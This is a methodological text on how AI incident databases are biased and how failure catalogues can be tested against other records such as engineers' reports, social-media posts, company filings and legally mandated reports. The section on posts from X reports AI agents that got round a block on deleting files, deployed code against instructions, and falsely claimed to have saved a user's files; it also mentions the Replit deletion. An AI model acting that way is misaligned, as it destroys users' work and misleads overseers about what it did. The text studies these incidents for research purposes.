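The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied give some idea of which incidents get recorded. One or more of 16 large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Tesla and OpenAI, had developed or deployed the system in 35% of them. Tesla crashes accounted for 41 incidents, and attempted or successful scams, almost all using deepfakes, accounted for another 44. In 9.4% of incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80% of those involved deepfakes.

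Individual contributors' interests also affect what the database contains. Seven incidents concern the police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. The team suspects sampling bias because a small group of editors had submitted many of the reports. Since nearly all the media reports are in English, the database contains little about failures that only the local press covered in another language. Mengesha and colleagues learned from AIID that some contributors use translation tools to look for such cases, but most don't search actively.

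*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts AIAAC incidents by country. The United States accounts for 424 incidents (46.9%), followed by the United Kingdom with 59 and China with 53. The study takes this as a sign that incident databases may reflect the biases of their submitters and reviewers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, also lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking AI companies as a limitation. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet.

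None of these counts measures bias by itself. Tesla has many cars on the road and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so both should appear often. The comparison between Britain and China is stronger evidence of bias, because China has about twenty times as many people and uses AI widely, yet has fewer entries. To measure the bias, a researcher would need an independent list of failures and would have to check what share of each kind reached the database. A short literature search found no such comparison by language or region for AIID or AIM.

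Figures from Mengesha and colleagues allow a very rough comparison between two kinds of harm in the United States in 2025:

- **Deepfake investment scams.** AIID had 21 matching records. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public body or a Better Business Bureau, which would mean some 92,000 victims, or one record for every 4,400.
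- **Chatbots that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.** AIID had 12 matching records. The team estimates that there were about 4 million such conversations, or one record for every 330,000.

By this estimate, the scams were about 75 times as likely to produce a record. The units are not closely comparable, since losing one's savings is a more definite event than receiving a bad answer, and a few records cover thousands of cases. Both totals are also estimates that depend on several assumptions. But the result suggests that the twentyfold difference in the earlier example is not extreme.

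### Slow harms and failures that somebody stopped

Jiao and colleagues discuss this problem in their study of 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of which came from the OECD's monitor. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, and addiction or compulsive use for 79. The team warns against concluding that sexualisation and sexual exploitation do more harm than emotional dependence or subtle persuasion. Those harms develop in private over weeks or months and rarely produce a single event that a journalist could report.

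A slow failure usually enters a database only when it ends in a sudden event. In one of the team's cases, a fourteen-year-old boy formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The team points out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. Without the death, there would probably have been no record. Reporting bias may therefore affect coverage by kinds less than coverage by occurrences, because one case is enough to show that a kind of failure exists but shows almost nothing about how many children have formed similar attachments.

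The team also didn't record the country of each incident, so nobody can use the data to check for regional gaps. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator, and none came from a child. The team assigned no incidents to desensitisation, a type of psychological harm in the codebook, but that isn't good evidence that it doesn't happen.

The team also gave each incident only one failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm. For the boy's death, this was a design that encouraged over-reliance or misled users into treating the chatbot as human. The team noted that the service had no procedure for directing users who mentioned self-harm to help, but the counts leave out this contributing failure. A catalogue with no row for missing crisis procedures would therefore not score any worse for that gap in a test on these codes. Reporting bias probably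 makes this problem worse, because journalists can't see which procedures a company lacks as easily as they can read a chat log.

Incident records also contain few failures that a safeguard stopped. Mengesha and colleagues found a sign of this in Verizon's annual reports on cyberattacks of all kinds. Among financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. For the financial sector as a whole, the shares were 28% and 34%. The team attributes this to large firms dealing with unsuccessful attacks internally and bringing in outside investigators mainly after a breach. If AI failures follow the same pattern, a database will contain few failures that existing controls usually catch. A hazard analyst needs to know about these failures too, because the next system may not have the same controls.

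### Conclusions that survive the bias

A well-documented misfit refutes a claim that the catalogue is complete, even if the press paid it unusual attention or many other failures went unreported, because the catalogue still has no category for it. For the same reason, the catalogue lacks at least as many kinds of failure as there are distinct kinds among the confirmed misfits.

Rankings of failure modes by frequency are much less secure. Malicious use was the most common failure mode in the sample that Li and colleagues studied, but it may be the most common in the world or only the most visible. Comparing two catalogues on the same incidents isn't safe either, even though both face the same bias, because a catalogue that covers hidden failures well gets little credit for it.

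A biased database can still show trends if its bias stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods measured in the same way. If a database captures 2% of a certain kind of failure each year and its count rises from 40 to 80, the actual number of failures has also doubled.

The same applies to residue, except that the proportional change is preserved in the odds and not in the percentage. The observed ratio of misfits to fits is always *r* times the true one. If *r* is 1/20, a rise in true residue from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 0.55% to 1.2%, and both the true and observed odds increase by a factor of 2.25. But in two samples of 1,000 incidents each, that would be about 6 misfits against 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

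### Whether the bias is stable

The case study on chatbots and self-harm offers a test of the assumption. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all American chatbot users, then multiplied by the estimated share of answers that were unsuitable. This gave an estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many.

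Over the same period, matching records in AIID rose from 2 to 12. If the estimates are right, a harmful conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to lead to a record in 2025 as in 2024. Lawsuits and prominent news stories about teenagers' deaths may well explain the difference. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a rise at least this steep about 6% of the time, so this is only tentative evidence that reporting changed. The team based its own trend on the estimated conversations, not the records. Because the number of people seeking such support had tripled, it concluded that conversations of this kind had become safer on average.

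Attention to incidents can also fade, so a fall in reported incidents per unit of use may not mean that AI has become more reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The number of generative-AI incidents in AIID roughly doubled, while companies' spending on model access grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. A combination of several measures of incidents and use showed a fall of more than 80%, which the paper interpreted as a sign that the technology is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

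A decline in reporting would produce the same pattern. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this and describe two opposing effects on AIID. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. They suspect that the loss of coverage is by far the larger effect, though they don't measure either. They also tested their incident index by leaving out one or two data sources. Without AIID, it would have grown 5.9-fold instead of 3.8-fold. This is consistent with AIID missing a growing share of incidents, but some of the other sources are companies' own moderation figures, which rise when a company invests in detection. The lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, and the team argues for such insurance in the report.

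Reporting seems to have increased for one kind of failure and may have decreased for others, so its effect on the residue doesn't cancel out. If the true residue stays at 10% while the reporting rate for uncatalogued failures rises from a twentieth to a fifth of the rate for catalogued ones, the observed residue rises from 0.55% to 2.2%. A tester might conclude from this fourfold rise that the catalogue was quickly becoming outdated, even though only the news coverage had changed.

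Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of reports attached to each incident to track media attention. The number ranges from 1 to 58 in AIID, and often a single contributor submitted most of an incident's reports. One contributor told them that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A better way to track coverage is to run the same search in the same set of newspapers for each year, separately for each main type of system. The tester can then recalculate the trend in residue without the types whose coverage changed most. If the residue no longer rises, increased coverage explains the original rise at least as well as an outdated catalogue does.

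## Checking the result against other kinds of records

The most direct way to look for failures that the news missed is to repeat the classification on records produced in a different way. The tester changes only the source, keeping the same catalogue version, coding rules and, if possible, coders, and reports the two samples separately.

If an incident in the new sample fits no category and nothing like it appears in the first sample, news coverage had hidden a gap in the catalogue. Comparing the share of misfits in the two samples also gives a rough estimate of *r*, the rate at which uncatalogued failures get reported relative to catalogued ones. Suppose 3% of news incidents fit no category, but 15% of a company's internal incidents don't. The odds of a misfit are 0.031 in the news and 0.176 inside the company, so *r* is about one sixth. This assumes that the internal records have no such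 reporting bias, but they always have some. Kumar and colleagues point out that even the Agent Incident Registry, which adds vulnerability reports and research demonstrations to the news, mostly reflects who chooses to publish.

| Kind of record | How a failure gets in | What mostly stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' incident reports | A monitor raises an alarm, or a person complains | Wrong output that nobody notices, and harm outside the company |
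| Users' posts | Somebody finds the behaviour striking and shares it | Confidential work |
| Developers' notes on their models | A developer expects a weakness | Most misuse |
| Companies' financial filings | A company expects the risk to cost it money | Harm that falls on other people |
| Reports required by law | The event meets a legal definition | Lesser harm and most near misses |

### Incidents recorded by engineers

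The 150 incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* come from the people who had to repair the systems. Public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects supplied 97, and companies supplied the other 53 as anonymised reports from 2024 and 2025. Each incident involved at least two AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. Two researchers coded the incidents independently and then merged their codes into 23 failure modes:

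| Where the failure began | Incidents | Two most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents for the model to use) | 38 | Out-of-date or mismatched search index (16); queries unlike the stored documents (11) |
| Generation | 31 | Hallucination from irrelevant documents (12); a change in output format (8) |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool that holds up everything else (10); a change in a tool's data format (8) |
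| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 28 | Endless retries (9); agents starved of resources (8) |
| Integration | 24 | Data types converted wrongly (8); mismatched text encodings (7) |

At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that turned documents into numbers for searching but not the one that did the same for users' questions. The system kept writing fluent answers, mostly from the wrong documents, until a user complained nine days later. Of the 150 incidents, 51% were silent failures like this one, in which every health check passed while the output was wrong. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

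The study doesn't compare its incidents with news reports, but some modes are more newsworthy than others. A model talked out of its safety rules or an agent that gained permissions it shouldn't have could make the news, but a stale index or a mismatched text encoding rarely would. In one incident, a tiny rounding difference made a system silently drop 23% of its results. If a newspaper did report a failure like that, it would probably describe only the bad answers, and a coder would have to guess at the cause.

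Every incident in these records has a known cause, which solves one of the main problems with news reports, but the records create a new problem with scope. Eight of the modes named in the study, covering 61 incidents (41%), could occur in software without machine learning. Microsoft's 2019 list has no row for endless retries, and it would be unfair to call that a gap in a list of machine-learning failures. The mismatched index is a harder case. It was an ordinary configuration mistake, but it did damage only because the system searched by learned representations. The tester has to decide before classifying the incidents whether the catalogue covers the model alone or the whole system.

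The kappa of 0.84 is weaker evidence of reliable coding than it looks, because the two researchers calculated it after two rounds of reconciling their codes. The company incidents come from a small number of organisations, and the open-source ones mostly from two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Requiring a root cause also excludes unexplained failures. The frequencies may therefore not hold elsewhere.

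For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a much larger source, Microsoft's internal incident database. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from other cloud services. People such as customers and engineers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other services.

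Part of the reason is that 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and users were often the ones who noticed bad model output. A tester who used only the incidents raised by monitors would lose more than a third of the total, including many in which the model itself went wrong. The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, however, so it doesn't measure how many failures both people and monitors missed.

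For symptoms and causes, the team studied only severe incidents with a detailed root cause. Of these, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid model output, which is what most failure catalogues are about. Readers can't calculate a margin of error for these shares because Microsoft's policy kept the number of incidents secret. The kappas of 0.89 to 0.93 also somewhat overstate how well the labellers agreed, because the team repeated the labelling several times and reported the best round.

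The recorded repairs don't reliably show which incidents belong in the same row. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but code changes were only 7.6% of the fixes, because engineers under time pressure often roll back to an earlier version first. A tester who groups incidents by the control that would have prevented them has to identify that control from the cause.

Few outsiders will get access to such a database. A tester could instead ask a company to classify its own incidents and release only the count for each row and a one-sentence description of each incident that doesn't fit. That would reveal little about customers but still show where the catalogue has gaps.

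### Behaviour that users post online

Some failures annoy a user but injure no one and attract no press coverage. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for one group of these failures on X. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the user or developer wants, and they also counted related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

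The search covered five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and narrowed the posts in four steps:

1. Keyword searches found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with a scheming term or an expression of shock, and contained an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
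4. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

One agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. Another sent code to a live system despite instructions not to. A third repeatedly said it had saved a user's files when it hadn't, and the user lost them. These incidents resemble the Replit deletion, which also came to light on X, and they suggest that the gap it exposed in Microsoft's 2019 list matters beyond that one famous case.

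Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that AIID had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they collected from posts on X, though they don't give a percentage. They attribute this to journalists' preference for novelty, human stories and measurable harm. The posts are also a selective sample, because people on X are more likely than most to work in technology and many professionals can't share what happens at work.

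The evidence is also weaker than an engineer's report. A user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instructions that provoked the behaviour. Links to a chat on the provider's site are more reliable because users can't edit the conversation. Under the evidence rule suggested earlier, a screenshot from an unknown user would support "potential" at most. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, so raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182.

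The team checked the scoring on 52 posts. Two human reviewers reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a consensus is easier to match than another individual, as in the MIT pilot, and because the team chose Opus 4.6 for doing best of nine models on those same posts. Scheming is also hard to tell from incompetence, since an agent may delete a file because it misunderstood the request. This matters less for a catalogue of failure modes, which needs a row for the deletion either way.

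These posts can't be used to calculate a coverage percentage for a general catalogue, because the keyword search targeted one group of failures. They also don't show how often agents misbehave. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, nearly three times as fast as the posts that passed the first screening, but several new agents came out during those months. More use, different behaviour or more reporting could each explain part of the rise.

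### Risks that developers and companies expect

A tester can also compare incidents with what people expect to go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many copied from card to card. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,863 distinct risks.

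Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the mentions into the seven MIT domains, and compared them with 967 risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents in AIID. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of developers' mentions but 27% of incidents, and safety failures and limitations made up 37% and 24%. The other five domains were rarer on the model cards:

| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | AIID |
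|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap between 18% and 4% for socioeconomic and environmental harm is consistent with slow harms rarely reaching the news. But the three sources count different things. A warning on a model card or a risk in an academic paper is not an event, and some harms that researchers worry about may not have happened yet. The model-card figures also include duplicates, so a warning that thousands of developers copied counts thousands of times.

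The 2,863 distinct risks are more useful to a tester than the percentages. Some, such as "makes mistakes", are too vague to classify, but others are very specific, such as poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens. If no row in a catalogue would prompt an analyst to ask about such a weakness, the catalogue may have a gap, though the tester should confirm this with a real failure.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe the risks that matter to their investors. *Whose Risks Count?* compares 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the incident. Two language models sorted incidents and passages from the filings into the 24 MIT subdomains. On 100 incidents, the main model agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.92.

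In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), the company had never disclosed that type of risk. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, in 99 only afterwards, and in 7 only before. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as damage to the news media or the concentration of power. A carmaker can lose money over a crash, but it is hard for anyone to sue a company over harm to society as a whole.

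The study also shows how much the result depends on how broad the categories are. For the same filings, the companies missed 50% of the incidents with the 24 subdomains, 42% with the seven broader domains, and 26% if any mention of AI harm counted as a match. Testing a failure catalogue by its headings instead of its rows will produce a similar improvement without any change to the catalogue.

The filings are a disappointing source of new incidents. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. About three-quarters of the original 9,001 involved no company that files with the regulator, and matching reduced the share of malicious use from 43% to 8%. The study also started from incidents already in the databases, so it couldn't find any that the databases lack. A tester could instead search the filings for harm that a company admits it experienced, then check whether AIID or AIM has a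 record of it.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

The size of the overlap between two lists of incidents gives an estimate of how many failures neither list contains. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake.

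For failures, let *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> be the number of incidents on each list and *m* the number on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m*/*n*<sub>2</sub>, estimates the share of all failures on the first list, *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*. Solving for the total gives

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to deadly incidents at sea. It notes which reporting systems recorded each incident and estimates the unobserved incidents separately for each group. A tester can similarly estimate the total separately for failures with and without a row in the catalogue. Here is an invented example:

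| | List A | List B | On both | Seen at least once | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a row | 100 | 60 | 20 | 140 | 300 |
| Has no row | 20 | 20 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| All | 120 | 80 | 24 | 176 | 400 |

Of the 176 failures that appear on at least one list, 140 have a row in the catalogue, so observed coverage is 80%. The method estimates that another 224 failures are on neither list, which brings the total to 400, and that the catalogue covers 300 of these, or 75%. The estimate is lower than observed coverage because uncatalogued failures were less likely to appear on a list in this example, and the method corrects for that by estimating the totals for catalogued and uncatalogued failures separately.

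The estimate is fragile because only four uncatalogued failures appear on both lists. If there had been three, the estimated total of uncatalogued failures would be 133 instead of 100. A tester who overlooks a shared incident because the two records use different dates or company names also makes *m* too small and the total too large.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one is no more likely to be on the other. AIID and AIM break this assumption, since they probably draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 200 reach the press, and each database independently picks up 60% of those 200. Each then has 120 incidents, with 72 on both, and the formula gives 120 × 120/72 = 200, which is the number of failures in the press and leaves out the other 800.

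In practice it would probably miss more, because prominent stories are likely to get into both databases. If each database contains 90% of 100 prominent stories and 30% of 100 minor ones, each still has 120 incidents, but now 90 are in both. The estimate falls to 160, fewer than the 200 failures in the press.

Adding AIAAIC as a third list wouldn't help much. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they can't recover a kind of failure that none of the lists could have recorded. A better pair would be news records and engineers' incident reports from the same companies, though even these aren't fully independent. A failure reported in the news is almost certain to get an internal report too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

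### Reports required by law

Mandatory reporting could reveal incidents that companies would otherwise not disclose. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in three laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models.

| Law | What companies must report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
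| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California |

Under Article 73, a company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

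The European duty, set out in Article 73 of the AI Act, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before then. The EU has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 2027.

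Neither the EU law nor the two state laws require reports to be published. The European reports also go to different national authorities and to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine them, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Outside testers will therefore see few of these reports unless the authorities choose to release them.

The reports should contain information about causes that news articles usually lack. The European Commission's draft form includes questions about what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and the final report is expected to give a definitive root cause. A regulator could classify the reports itself and publish the count for each row of the catalogue, with an anonymised description of every incident that doesn't fit.

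Even a complete set of reports would omit many failures. The Replit deletion probably wouldn't qualify under any of the three laws, since nobody was hurt, a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, and the loss was far from catastrophic. A lender can't report drift in its credit model that it hasn't noticed. Most near misses would also be left out, although California's clause on deceptive models covers behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone. These reports would be a good source for testing a catalogue's rows about severe failures, but not its other rows.

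### Crash reports and confidential aviation reports

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes, and it publishes the reports as files that anyone can download. The requirement applies if the system was active within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not anyone blames the system. The reports therefore include crashes that no newspaper covered and many in which another driver hit the automated car. The latter belong under "out of scope" in a test of a failure catalogue.

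The files still can't give a failure rate, because they don't include how many miles the vehicles drove. A company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while the makers of others may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Several companies can report the same crash, and a company can withhold the description of events as confidential business information. Without that description, a coder often has to choose "not enough information".

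NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976, collects voluntary accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the accounts to a public database, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The people who write these accounts often know why something went wrong, which is hard to learn from a crash file.

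These reports can't be used to calculate failure rates either, because nobody knows what share of mistakes people report, and a rise may mean only that they are reporting a larger share. NASA also doesn't verify most of the accounts. But the reports do include failures that somebody caught in time.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. A company that wants to test its own checklist could start a small system itself. Engineers and support staff would report near misses to someone outside their chain of command, who would remove the names before a coder reads the accounts.
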